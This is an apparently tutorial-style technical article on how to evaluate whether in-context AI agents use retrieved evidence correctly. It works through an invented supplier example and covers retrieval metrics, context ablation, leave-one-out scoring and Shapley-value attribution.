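# How to evaluate whether an in-context agent uses retrieved evidence correctly

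## What an in-context agent is and what correct use of evidence means

An in-context agent is a model that takes a sequence of actions and adapts to its task without changing its weights, the numerical parameters set by training. Anything it learns after training must come from its context, which is all the input it has when it chooses an action. This can include instructions, the task history, search results, tool outputs and stored records retrieved by the surrounding software. Research assistants that browse the web, coding agents that keep notes from one repair to the next, and game-playing models that improve over repeated attempts can all work this way.

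Developers usually evaluate in-context agents by results, such as the share of tasks they complete. These results don't show how an agent used its evidence, because it can reach the right answer even if it lacked the right document, ignored it, or gave it too much or too little weight. An agent that answers correctly for a bad reason is likely to fail when that reason favors a wrong answer.

### Acting with fixed weights

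Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of agents that learn by trial and error while their environment changes, write such an agent as a policy:

π(a | o, C)

A policy assigns a probability to each action *a* the agent could take, given the current observation *o*, such as a customer's latest message, and the context *C*. The probabilities also depend on the weights, but these stay fixed throughout deployment, so the notation omits them. Conventional reinforcement learning uses rewards to adjust the weights after new experience, whereas an in-context agent can adapt only through changes to *C*. If it responds differently to the same observation on Monday and Friday, either the context has changed or the difference comes from random sampling.

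Run and Ding treat the process that fills the context as a function that takes the interaction history, any external memory and a budget, such as a maximum length or number of retrieved items, and returns *C*. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a compact example. The agent begins each new task with an empty store. When an episode (one complete attempt) ends, the agent adds its record of observations, actions and rewards. At every step of a later episode, it turns its recent experience into a vector and looks up the stored stretches with the most similar vectors. It then re-ranks them by adding to each similarity score a score for the total reward of the episode the stretch came from, and the model acts on the top few. Schmied and colleagues call similarity "relevance" and the reward score "utility", since a record can resemble the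 present situation without being useful in it. In simple grid mazes, the agent outperformed earlier in-context methods with only 50 steps in its context, while theirs held two whole episodes. In robotics simulations and video games, neither the agent nor the earlier methods improved over repeated attempts.

Agents built on language models use three main forms of evidence. Search results and tool outputs provide information about the outside world, such as a web page, a price list or the printout of a simulation. Raw records preserve earlier attempts step by step. Condensed lessons are short pieces of advice drawn from such attempts, such as a reminder to check delivery terms before comparing prices. The distinction between raw and condensed experience comes from *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Memory-Centric Continual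 Learning for AI Agents* (2026), an overview of agents that learn through stored memory, sorts the same material by use into episodic records of what happened, semantic records of what is known and procedural records of how to act. The same sentence can be semantic when the agent retrieves it as a fact and procedural when it retrieves it as an instruction. Condensing makes experience easier to reuse, but it tends to remove details an agent needs to decide how far to trust a claim, such as when and where the claim held and with what confidence.

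Besides the context, the agent has parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training. The agent can answer from this knowledge when the evidence does not provide an answer.

### The supplier case

A simple invented example shows what correct use of evidence would look like. A purchasing agent must order from supplier A or supplier B. Exactly one of them is reliable, and the agent starts with no reason to prefer either, so the prior odds are even. Its search returns three documents. Two are ordinary reports that name A as the reliable supplier, but one is a copy of the other. The third is from an inspector and names B. Ordinary reports are right 80% of the time, and inspectors are right 95% of the time.

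The strength of a document is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the document is if one supplier is reliable than if the other is. For an ordinary report, the ratio is 0.80/0.20 = 4 in favour of A. For the inspector's report, it is 0.95/0.05 = 19 in favour of B. The copy has a ratio of 1 because, once the original exists, a copy is equally likely whichever supplier is reliable. If the original report and the inspector err independently, the agent should multiply the prior odds by these ratios, following Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs. The odds come to 19 to 4 for B, so the belief in B is 19/(19 + 4) = 0.826.

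An agent that doesn't notice the copying multiplies 4 by 4 and gets 19/(19 + 16) = 0.543. Another agent takes a majority vote among the documents and orders from A. The search worked in both cases, since every agent received the same three documents, and the agents differ only in how they weight them.

Decision theorists are familiar with the mistake of treating related signals as independent and so double counting them, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls "correlation neglect". Some language models are prone to it and others are not. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models three reports from each of two sources and described the exact process that generated them, so the correct belief could be calculated in every case. When one source's three reports only repeated each other and were worth a single report, Claude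 Haiku 5.5 treated them as worth about 2.9. When the reports partly overlapped and three agreeing ones were worth 1.702 independent reports, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed them at 1.700 and 1.702. However, the prompt stated how closely the reports were related, which a purchasing agent would have to find out for itself.

The way evidence is divided into records can change how much weight a model gives it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented 160 words from one source to four small open models, either as a single record or as four. Splitting the text raised the source's influence on the answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, even though the words and their order stayed the same. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar tendency to treat the volume of evidence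 as its strength, which is also the error in majority voting. Shared origins are harder to recognize when the evidence isn't copied verbatim. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), three agents that share a model family, a search index or an upstream tool may provide much less independent information than one would expect from three messages.

### Selection, dependence, weighting and validity

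Selection determines which evidence enters the context. Run and Ding distinguish it from what they call trust, the influence each item then has on the action. An agent can retrieve the right record and still fail because an outdated record of a highly rewarded episode has more influence on its action. Conversely, an agent with no retriever, whose entire history is in its context, can succeed if the model gives the misleading parts little influence. Retrieval is also much easier to inspect than trust because it can be logged. Trust is sometimes an explicit reliability score, but in a plain transformer, the architecture behind most language models, it arises from the model's internal computation without a separate component for it. An evaluator then has to infer it from behaviour or from measurements inside the model.

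Dependence and weighting are two aspects of influence that need separate tests. Dependence is whether an item changes the agent's decision at all. According to Zhao and colleagues, an agent does not rely on a stored experience if altering that experience leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. Weighting is how strongly each item moves the decision compared with how strongly it should. The double-counting purchaser is right to depend on the inspector's report but still gets the weights wrong.

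Asking an agent which source is more reliable does not show how much weight it gives each source when choosing between them. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave 13 models pairs of contradictory sources with different track records, then swapped the track records to see whether the models' choices changed accordingly. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but the swap shifted its choices by 0 percentage points. GPT-6 Sol identified it every time, and the swap shifted its choices by 100 percentage points. When the prompt included a trusted check that settled the dispute, both models scored 100%, so a test with only such questions would have rated them equal.

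Weighting is usually a matter of degree. *MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets one of three target levels of influence for each proposition in an agent's memory: no trace in the answer, limited support, or control of a main conclusion. A judging model then rates the level of influence each proposition actually had. The best of nine models, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the target for every proposition in only 28.4% of its responses. Eight of the nine erred more towards giving memories too much influence than too little. The three-level scale is coarse and would miss the difference between 0.826 and 0.543 if both agents wrote the same recommendation.

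An item of evidence is valid if it still describes the environment and the reward that the agent now faces. Suppose supplier A moved production to a new factory last month. An accurate report from the spring is now stale evidence, because it was valid when its author recorded it but no longer is. The weight an item deserves depends on its validity, so an agent that still gives the spring report its full factor of 4 is making a weighting error. Tests with deliberately stale evidence are designed to detect this kind of error. An old record becomes valid again if earlier conditions return, so age alone does not determine validity.

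### The marginal value of an item

Run and Ding measure the worth of a context item *c* by comparing decisions made with it and without it:

ν(c) = E[ Q(s, a | C) − Q(s, a | C without c) ]

*Q* is the agent's expected reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* and continuing from there. The agent chooses an action once with the item in view and once without it, and E averages over situations and over the randomness in retrieval and choice. The evidence is helpful if ν is positive and harmful if ν is negative. If ν is near zero, the item may be on topic but doesn't affect the quality of the decision.

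In the supplier case, let an order from the reliable supplier earn 1 and any other order 0. On the full evidence B is reliable with probability 0.826, so an order from B is worth 0.826 and an order from A 0.174. If the majority voter settles ties by a coin toss, the values are:

| Agent | Order | Value of the inspector's report | Value of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs correctly | B | +0.652 | 0 |
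| Counts the copy as independent | B | +0.652 | 0 |
| Takes a majority vote | A | 0 | −0.326 |

The copy harms one agent but not another, so an item's marginal value depends on the agent and the rest of its context. Run and Ding define validity through this quantity, which would make the same document valid for the careful agent and invalid for the voter. It is clearer to use validity for the fit between the item and the world, and ν for what the item does for a given agent. Marginal value can also miss a large distortion of belief when the distortion changes no decision that the evaluator observes. In the table, the double-counting agent has exactly the same values as the agent that weighs correctly, although the copy cut its belief in B from 0.826 to 0.543.

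### Why a correct answer does not prove correct use

Suppose that B is the reliable supplier and the agent orders from B. The agent may have weighed everything correctly, but it may also have counted the copy as a separate report, read only the inspector's report and become 95% sure, or opened no document and followed a preference for B left over from training. Further cases can distinguish these agents. With one more copy of the ordinary report, the correct belief in B is still 0.826, but the double-counting agent's belief falls to 19/(19 + 64) = 0.229 and it switches to A. Outcomes also depend on chance. The agent with perfect weights will be wrong in about 17% of such cases, and in those the majority voter will be right.

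Agents often answer from parametric knowledge. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, with every search tool switched off and four attempts per question, solved 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research. When agents searched and found a supporting document, they visibly used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Stored lessons can mislead an evaluator in another way. Zhao and colleagues found that removing a web agent's condensed lessons lowered its success rate, but replacing their text with meaningless symbols made little difference, which suggests that the lessons helped for some reason other than their content.

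Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, traced what coding agents did with the entries that three memory systems supplied during 8,000 software repair attempts. Most entries were irrelevant, and between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones went unused, but those the agents acted on helped far more often than they harmed. Success rates alone would not have shown this, because they stayed within 0.4 percentage points of those of an agent without memory. Of the attempts in which memory helped, 23.2% still failed, while 5 of the 16 in which it did harm succeeded. An AI judge made these ratings from recordings, so they describe what an agent appears to have done with an entry and cannot establish what would have happened without it.

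A wrong answer also does not prove that the agent misused its evidence. Among 100 sampled replies in *Loyal Agents* (2026), 19 combined a wrong action with reasoning that was faithful to the evidence, while 8 combined a correct action with weak grounding. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose software kept long tool outputs out of the context. These agents computed the correct value about as often as they did without this change, but gave it as their answer less often, frequently because they cut off digits instead of rounding.

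A first step is to sort errors by whether the agent had retrieved the relevant evidence. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) does this for three memory systems and classifies 61–62% of their errors as occurring after successful retrieval. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) defines a retrieval failure as a case where the system did not surface enough information to answer, and a utilization failure as a case where it retrieved at least one relevant memory but the answer was still wrong. These definitions overlap. If a purchasing agent retrieved only a single ordinary report and ordered from A, its error would fit both, even though it weighed that report correctly.

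## Measuring whether the right evidence reached the agent

The search may fail to find the evidence, the software may cut it while assembling the context, or the model may receive it without making better decisions. Recall and precision measure the search, survival measures how much of the retrieved evidence remains in the assembled context, and the gain in the agent's score measures the effect on decisions.

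### Retrieval recall and precision

Let *E* be the set of items that a task requires and *R* the set that the retriever returns. Then:

recall = |E ∩ R| / |E|

precision = |E ∩ R| / |R|

In the supplier case, the agent needs the original ordinary report and the inspector's report. Its search returned both, plus a copy of the ordinary report, so recall was 1 and precision was 2/3. If the search had returned only the original and the copy, recall and precision would both have been 1/2, and even an agent that reasoned perfectly would have ordered from A.

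Retrievers usually return a ranked list, so evaluators count only the first *k* items. Recall@5, for example, is recall within the top five. A looser measure, hit@5, gives full credit if at least one required item is in the top five. This is reasonable when any one of the items is enough, but it overstates success when the agent needs several. For example, the search that missed the inspector's report would still have counted as a hit.

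Choosing a retrieval method by its average score can also mean choosing one that almost always fails when an agent most needs its memory. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RealCompanion*, released 27,218 messages from ten people's conversations with an AI companion, and labelled which earlier messages a good reply would need. The five most recent messages included a needed one in 95.9% of all cases, but in just 2.2% of those where the reply depended on something outside the current thread. BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, scored 23.6% overall and 24.8% on those distant cases.

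### Evidence lost between retrieval and the context

After a search, software has to fit the results into a limited number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. *VITAL-RAG* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured what coding agents lose at this step, using 16,490 code-completion tasks in Java and Python, each labelled with the code it needed from another file. The required code was in the top five results for 64.16% of tasks, but it survived in full in a 4,096-token input for 39.59%. So in almost two fifths of the tasks where the retriever found the required code, the software cut some or all of it.

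Two separate problems kept required code out of the context. First, a retriever may list the same function several times, as a signature, a body and a call from elsewhere, and these repeats take places from other functions. Lu and colleagues fixed this by grouping all views of a function under one entry. Second, the software often cut off the part of an entry that mattered. Their remedy was to write a short description of each function, followed by the lines of code around the part that best matched the task. The results show what each change contributed:

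| Setup | Required code in top five | Survives in 4K input |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 46.56% | 25.08% |
| Grouping only | 64.16% | 39.59% |
| Better cutting only | 46.54% | 46.15% |
| Both changes | 64.16% | 63.67% |

Grouping brought more of the required code into the top five but did nothing to stop the later loss. Better cutting almost eliminated that loss and shortened the average input from 2,720 tokens to 1,751. Without better cutting, even an 8K input preserved the required code in only about 41% of tasks. The survival measure gives no credit for partial code, although an agent could sometimes manage with the part that remained.

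Better survival does not guarantee an equal improvement in the agent's work. Lu and colleagues also had three models write functions for 355 tasks and tested the results. With their method, 515 of 1,065 attempts passed, compared with 455 for the best of three other methods. However, 515 matches the pass rate they report for a version with an extra step, in which the agent writes a second program from different evidence and sometimes submits that one instead. This step gained 59 passes and lost 11, so without it the lead would have been 12 passes rather than 60.

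### Why relevance is not usefulness

Traditional search metrics reward a retriever for ranking documents on the right topic near the top. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) argues that these metrics suit a person scanning down a page of results better than a model that receives all the passages together. They also treat an irrelevant passage as harmless, although a passage on the right topic that lacks the answer can mislead a model.

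*The Distracting Effect* (2025) measures this harm for each passage. The evaluator gives a model a question *q* and a single passage *p* that does not contain the answer, then records how likely the model is to answer anyway:

distracting effect = 1 − P(model declines to answer | q, p)

A score near 1 means the model nearly always treats the passage as if it contained the answer. In the supplier case, a page praising supplier A's customer service might score highly, even though it has no information about reliability.

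*Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) shows that relevance can be a poor predictor of performance. The experiment placed one document containing the answer among four others, which were either random or chosen by a retriever. The retrieved documents were more relevant than the random ones, but average relevance correlated with answering correctly at about −0.5, while metrics of usefulness correlated positively.

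*Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) therefore replaces human relevance grades with scores for how much each passage helps or distracts a model. In tests with six models and five benchmarks, its metric tracked answer accuracy up to 36% more closely than traditional ones. *Practical RAG Evaluation* uses no fixed penalty for distraction, on the grounds that recent models are often less vulnerable to it. Its metric is the share of the most useful available evidence that the retriever found. This would reveal a search that returned many passable reports on the two suppliers but missed the inspector's.

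It is less clear whether one model's scores can stand in for another's. *The Distracting Effect* found that different models largely agree on which passages are distracting, but *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that passages useful to one model are often not useful to another. This is probably because a misleading passage can fool many models in the same way, while a helpful one must supply something the particular model did not already know. Usefulness also depends on the rest of the context. According to *Beyond Relevance* (2026), most methods ignore this and score each document separately. Such a method would give the copied supplier report as much credit as the original. An evaluator has to test the agent with the whole set of documents to find out how useful that set is to it.

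### The four-condition protocol

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, proposes testing a model on the same questions under four conditions:

- No evidence: the model sees only the question.
- Full context: it sees all the available material, including passages it doesn't need.
- Retrieved evidence: it sees what the retriever selected.
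- Oracle evidence: it sees only the passages that annotators marked as necessary.

The model, instructions and scoring stay the same throughout. If *S_no* and *S_oracle* are the scores with no evidence and with oracle evidence, and *S_c* is the score with either the full context or the retrieved evidence, the share of the available gain that the model recovers is:

(S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

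Suppose two systems both score 0.60 with retrieved evidence and 0.90 with oracle evidence. Without evidence, the first scores 0.10 and the second 0.50. With retrieval, the first system achieves (0.60 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.625 of the gain possible with oracle evidence, while the second achieves (0.60 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.25. Most of the second system's score comes from parametric knowledge or lucky guesses, which we couldn't tell from its accuracy with retrieved evidence alone.

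Comparing the conditions also helps locate a failure. If a model does well with the full context but badly with retrieved evidence, the retriever probably left something out. If it does well only with oracle evidence, it may be failing to find or combine the right passages when others are present. A low score with oracle evidence can mean that the model cannot use the evidence even in isolation, or that the annotators missed a necessary passage.

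The ratio makes sense only if the denominator is positive, meaning that the oracle evidence improves the score. Xia excludes groups of questions where it does not. In a set of 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several passages, this removed 8 to 10 of 38 groups for each model. For the three models with a detailed breakdown, the excluded groups contained only questions comparing two things, which the models often answered correctly without evidence.

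Excluding such groups can hide real failures. In the supplier case, the majority voter tosses a coin when it has no evidence, so its expected score is 0.5. With oracle evidence, it has one report for each supplier and tosses a coin again, so the denominator is zero and the rule excludes the group. But with the retrieved documents, the extra copy makes it order from A, and its expected score falls to 0.174. An evaluator would see this drop only in the original scores.

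Even when the denominator is positive, the ratio can fall below 0 or above 1. A negative value means the model did worse with the context than without evidence. A value above 1 means the model did better than in the oracle condition, which can happen when retrieved passages include helpful neighbouring text that the annotators left out. Xia limits the ratio to between 0 and 1 when averaging across groups, but keeps the original values so readers can check for these cases.

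### Results on five open-weight models

Xia applied the protocol to five models with between 8 and 24 billion parameters. The questions came from an artificial test with contexts of up to 16K tokens, from HotpotQA, and from 2WikiMultiHopQA, another benchmark that requires combining passages. A keyword retriever supplied three chunks of text per question. The table gives the share of the available gain that each model recovered:

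| Model | Artificial, full | Artificial, retrieved | HotpotQA, full | HotpotQA, retrieved | 2Wiki, full | 2Wiki, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.583 | 0.981 | 0.906 | 0.639 | 0.610 | 0.381 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.535 | 0.994 | 0.787 | 0.557 | 0.534 | 0.367 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.515 | 0.842 | 0.719 | 0.536 | 0.369 | 0.215 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.760 | 0.938 | 0.742 | 0.568 | 0.371 | 0.254 |
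| Mistral-Small3.1-24B | 0.625 | 0.996 | 0.809 | 0.539 | 0.596 | 0.308 |

Retrieval helped every model on the artificial test but hurt every model on the other two, where the retriever often missed part of the chain of facts a question required. Better retrieval reduced this harm. When a search that combined keywords and meaning supplied 16 chunks, Qwen2.5-14B's share on HotpotQA rose from 0.639 to 0.762, still below its 0.906 with the full context.

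The artificial test is harder to interpret. In an extended version with three of the models, the share recovered from the full context roughly halved each time the context length doubled. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 0.599 at 8K tokens, 0.301 at 16K and 0.163 at 32K, and the other two models had almost the same values at 16K and 32K. At 32K, both Qwen models recovered everything when the evidence was in the last 10% of the context, and almost nothing when it was in the first 80%.

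Xia interprets this as difficulty finding evidence in long contexts, but the same pattern would appear if the software had passed only about the last 5,000 tokens to the models. The experiment's 32,768-token setting should have prevented such truncation at 8K and 16K, so it is only a possibility, though it would explain why models from different families declined at such similar rates. A log of how many tokens each model processed would settle the question, and evaluators should check this before concluding that a model ignored evidence in its context.

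We can calculate the same ratio for Behnam and colleagues' companion conversations, where a judging model scored each reply from 0 to 2. The average score was 1.431 with no context and 1.763 with the labelled messages. Ten messages chosen by BM25 gave 1.426, which recovered none of that gain. The ten most recent messages gave 1.625, which recovered 58% of it. BM25 was far better at finding distant memories, but few replies needed them, and it left out recent messages that most replies did need.

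For the same reason, an average gain can understate how much the right evidence helps when a message needs it. Replacing the last three messages with the labelled ones raised the average score by 0.140 overall, but by 0.455 on the 167 messages whose model reply depended on something from outside the current thread.

### Random and irrelevant records as controls

Retrieved records may improve an agent's performance for reasons unrelated to their content. For example, they make the context longer, and their heading may change how the model behaves. Behnam and colleagues found that labelling the same ten messages as retrieved memories, rather than as earlier parts of the chat, made models 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to bring up the past, even when the reply needed nothing from it. A good control therefore keeps the number, length, format and heading of the records the same, and replaces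 their content with random or irrelevant material.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, used such a control with models trained on invented facts. The models learned relations in one direction, such as "X contains Y", and then had to state some of them in reverse. They almost always failed from parametric knowledge alone, but did well when they also received the original fact among irrelevant ones. The improvement disappeared when the researchers supplied only irrelevant facts during both training and testing, so longer or more varied contexts could not have caused it.

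This control is limited because a model trained only on irrelevant records has no reason to learn to use its context. Schmied and colleagues studied this effect in their maze-like tasks by replacing retrieval with random sampling during training, but using normal retrieval in testing. Agents trained with retrieval improved most over repeated attempts, followed by those trained with random records from the same task. Those trained with random records from all tasks did poorly, which the researchers attribute to the agents learning to ignore the context.

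Both experiments show that relevant records matter for learning to use evidence. To test whether a trained agent benefits from the content of its retrieved records, an evaluator should keep the agent's weights fixed and replace the records with random ones only at test time. If the agent performs equally well, the content of the retrieved records is not responsible for its success on those tasks.

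Records chosen as irrelevant may still help the agent. Goyal, Friesen and colleagues (2022), in *Retrieval Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents in a grid world of several rooms either records from their current task or records from all 40 tasks. With the larger of two training sets, the agents succeeded 64% of the time with records from the current task and 74% with records from all tasks. Many of the tasks shared steps, such as fetching a key, so records from another task could be useful. An evaluator who treated records from other tasks as irrelevant would underestimate the value of retrieval.

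Goyal and colleagues also tested whether their agent improved only because retrieval required a larger network. They kept the additional parts of the network but gave them no records. Performance on ten Atari games dropped, so they concluded that the extra capacity did not account for the gains. This control differs from supplying random records because it removes the effects of receiving any records at all.

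Even perfect retrieval may help little if a model has not learned to use the retrieved evidence. In another version of their experiment, Lampinen and colleagues removed the training examples that showed a fact and its reversal together. The model still received the right fact at test time but answered only about 12% of the reversals correctly.

### One score for the whole context

Each of these tests scores a set of evidence, and agents that treat the individual items very differently can receive the same score. In the supplier case, one agent weighs the documents correctly, another counts the copy as independent, and a third reads only the inspector's report. All three order from B and recover all of the available gain, even though the first two hold different beliefs.

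Replacing all three documents with random ones would not distinguish these agents either, because each would go back to guessing. An evaluator has to remove or change the documents one at a time to find out which one affected the decision. The evaluator also needs the agent's probability for each supplier, not just its order, to measure how large the effect was.

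## Removing or replacing evidence and measuring the change

Context ablation means removing or replacing part of the context, keeping the rest the same, and measuring how the output changes. The method is simple, but its results are easy to misread. Removing a document that influences the agent can leave the output unchanged if something else in the context takes its place, and the edit itself can disrupt the agent's behavior.

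### Rescoring a fixed response

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so an evaluator can calculate how probable a finished response would have been under a different context. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the agent with the full context and save its response.
2. Calculate the log-probability of that response given the full context.
3. Delete one document, leave the response as it is, and calculate its log-probability again.
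4. Take the fall in log-probability as the document's score.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, divide the fall by the length of the response. For a question *q*, a context *C* and a response *y* of |*y*| tokens, the score of document *d* is:

score(d) = [log p(y | q, C) − log p(y | q, C without d)] / |y|

This is a leave-one-out score. For *k* documents, it takes *k* + 1 passes through the model, one with the full context and one for each deletion. The passes take fairly little compute because the model only has to process the existing response, not generate a new one.

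In the supplier case, suppose the response is the single token "B" and the agent gives it a probability equal to its belief in B. With all three documents, the ideal agent's belief is 0.826. Removing the inspector's report lowers it to 0.20, so that report scores ln(0.826/0.20) = 1.42. Removing either of the two matching reports leaves it at 0.826, so each scores 0. Removing both raises it to 0.95, so the pair scores −0.14. Liu and colleagues set negative scores to zero, which suits their aim of finding the documents that contributed to a response. An evaluator studying weighting should keep them, since a document that lowered the agent's confidence also influenced the agent.

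The evaluator can instead let the agent respond again with the edited context and compare the two answers. This shows what the agent would do, and it works with models whose providers don't disclose token probabilities. But it is less sensitive. An ideal purchasing agent still orders from B without one or both of the ordinary reports, so only removing the inspector's report changes its order. If the agent samples its responses, the evaluator also has to run each version many times to separate the effect of the edit from chance.

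Rescoring is sometimes too sensitive. If the response quotes the inspector, deleting the report makes the quoted words less likely, even if the agent would have reached the same conclusion without them. Rescoring can also be too insensitive when the response is long, because many unaffected words can hide a change in the one that matters. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) compared six models' predictions with and without the retrieved passages to try to tell whether each model had taken a value, usually a date, from the passages or from memory. The average AUC was 0.79 at the value itself, but 0.67 over the whole sentence. AUC is the chance that a random example of what the method is meant to detect scores higher than a random example of anything else, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

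### Testing the probe against relevance scores

Liu and colleagues tested whether their probe could find the documents needed for an answer. Each set contained two documents with different correct answers, and the rest were padding. When the padding came from unrelated questions, BM25 and a measure of semantic similarity both had AUCs close to 1 with 24 documents, while the probe had 0.829. The probe did better than both when the padding was on topic but contained no answer. With three documents, its AUC was 0.876, compared with 0.444 for BM25 and 0.484 for semantic similarity. With 24 documents, the probe's AUC was still 0.824.

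The first kind of padding makes relevance scores look good because pages about another topic are easy to reject. The second kind is closer to what a search engine returns. However, the researchers labelled documents by whether they contained a correct answer, not by whether the model had used them, so a plain text search for the correct answers would have separated the two groups perfectly. The experiment therefore gives good reason not to measure dependence by relevance to the question, but weaker reason to think that the model used every document the probe ranked highly.

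A positive score also needs a baseline. Liu and colleagues set a threshold that only 5% of unrelated documents would pass. When the model had written its response freely, up to 37% of on-topic passages that didn't contain an answer also passed. Some of these may be false positives, which the researchers link to longer and more hedged responses, but others may have influenced what the model wrote.

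Scores from contexts of different sizes are also hard to compare. In the same experiments, the share of documents that counted as used fell by about 38% each time the number of documents doubled. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a limit on the model's attention, but if only two documents matter, the share an ideal agent uses should halve with each doubling.

### How redundancy hides dependence

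The supplier case shows why a score of zero can be misleading. The table gives the belief in B for three agents after each removal:

| Removed | Weighs correctly | Counts the copy as independent | Reads only the inspector's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.826 | 0.543 | 0.950 |
| One ordinary report | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.950 |
| Both ordinary reports | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Inspector's report | 0.200 | 0.059 | 0.500 |

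Deleting one of the two ordinary reports doesn't change the ideal agent's belief, because the other report carries the same information. It also doesn't change the belief of the agent that never reads ordinary reports. Deleting one document at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that the ideal agent doesn't use these reports. Only deleting both distinguishes the two agents, because the ideal agent's belief then rises from 0.826 to 0.95 while the other agent's stays the same. The double-counting agent's belief does change when one copy is deleted, but only because it mistakenly counts the copies as separate evidence.

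A report may state the same figure in a chart, in the text beside it and in the summary. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this repetition matters in real documents. In their sample from MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of questions about long documents, about one question in five had a copy of a necessary fact outside the place that annotators had marked. The researchers then gave four models pages containing such copies, with parts masked. When they masked only the marked place, 76–94% of previously correct answers stayed correct, compared with 20–53% when they masked every known copy.

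Testing only the marked place would have missed the model's dependence on the fact for 41–56% of the correct answers, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 41%. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 4–10% of answers, so losing text in general does not explain the result. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, but the effect was large in all four models.

Yuan and colleagues distinguish three things an evaluator might want to know: whether a particular passage is necessary, whether the answer depends on the fact it states, and which copy the model read. The evaluator can test whether the passage is necessary by deleting it, and whether the answer depends on the fact by deleting all the copies. No combination of deletions can show which copy the model read, because if the purchasing agent treats the original report and its copy as interchangeable, it will behave the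 same way whichever it read.

Removing every copy of a fact requires finding them all. The researchers had a model write down the fact, search the document for other places that might state it, and check each one. Masking the places it confirmed closed 78% of the gap between masking one place and masking all of them. A cruder rule masked every block of text containing a key word or number. It lowered survival even further, but it covered three times the area and changed whether the model was correct on 9.5% of questions whose facts had no copies, compared with 3.3% when the model checked each place.

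A model's parametric knowledge can also act as a hidden copy of the evidence that the evaluator can't delete. Abbas and colleagues identified remembered answers by changing a value in the passages and seeing whether the model repeated the original. They then tested whether leave-one-out scores could pick out those answers, and the AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. They argue that a model can often produce the same value from memory or from another passage after a deletion, so the score stays low wherever the value originally came from. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) also reports that existing methods fail when the context overlaps with the model's knowledge, and warns that a method can rank sources consistently but not faithfully.

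### Dividing credit between overlapping documents

Shapley values, which come from game theory, give overlapping documents a share of the credit instead of zero. Imagine adding the documents to an empty context one by one and recording how much each changes the output when it arrives. The Shapley value of a document is its average change over every possible order:

φ(d) = average over all orders of [v(S with d) − v(S)]

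Here *S* is the set of documents that came before *d*, and *v* is the output being measured. In the supplier case, the log-odds of B (the logarithm of the odds in its favour) is a convenient choice of *v* because independent pieces of evidence add on this scale. For the ideal agent, the inspector's report has a value of ln 19 = 2.94. Whichever ordinary report arrives first lowers the log-odds by ln 4 = 1.39 and the other leaves it unchanged, so each has a value of −0.69. The three values sum to 1.56, which is the log-odds for a belief of 0.826.

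According to *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025), the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four standard conditions. These include that the values add up to the total effect, that documents with equal contributions receive equal values, and that a document which never changes anything receives zero. But −0.69 is a report's fair share of a joint effect, and an evaluator who reads it as the influence of that report alone will wrongly predict the effect of deleting either report, which is 0, and of deleting both, which is 1.39.

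The calculation also needs a result for every subset of documents, and the number of subsets grows from 8 for three documents to more than a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore describes the exact calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation by splitting an answer into key points, rating how well each source supports each point, and counting only the best source for each point in any subset. This handles overlap well, but a source rated as supporting the answer may not have influenced the model that wrote it.

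An influential earlier method estimates the effect of each source from a modest number of random deletions. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, divide the context into sources, usually sentences, and delete a random selection of them. They rescore the fixed response, repeat this with other random selections, and fit a linear model:

log[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

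The left side is the log-odds of the response, *b* is a constant, and each *x* is 1 if the source is present and 0 if the evaluator has deleted it. Each source's weight *w* is its score. Log-odds suit a linear model better than probabilities because they have no upper or lower limit. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Across two models and three benchmarks, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or outperformed leave-one-out scores, attention, gradients and text similarity.

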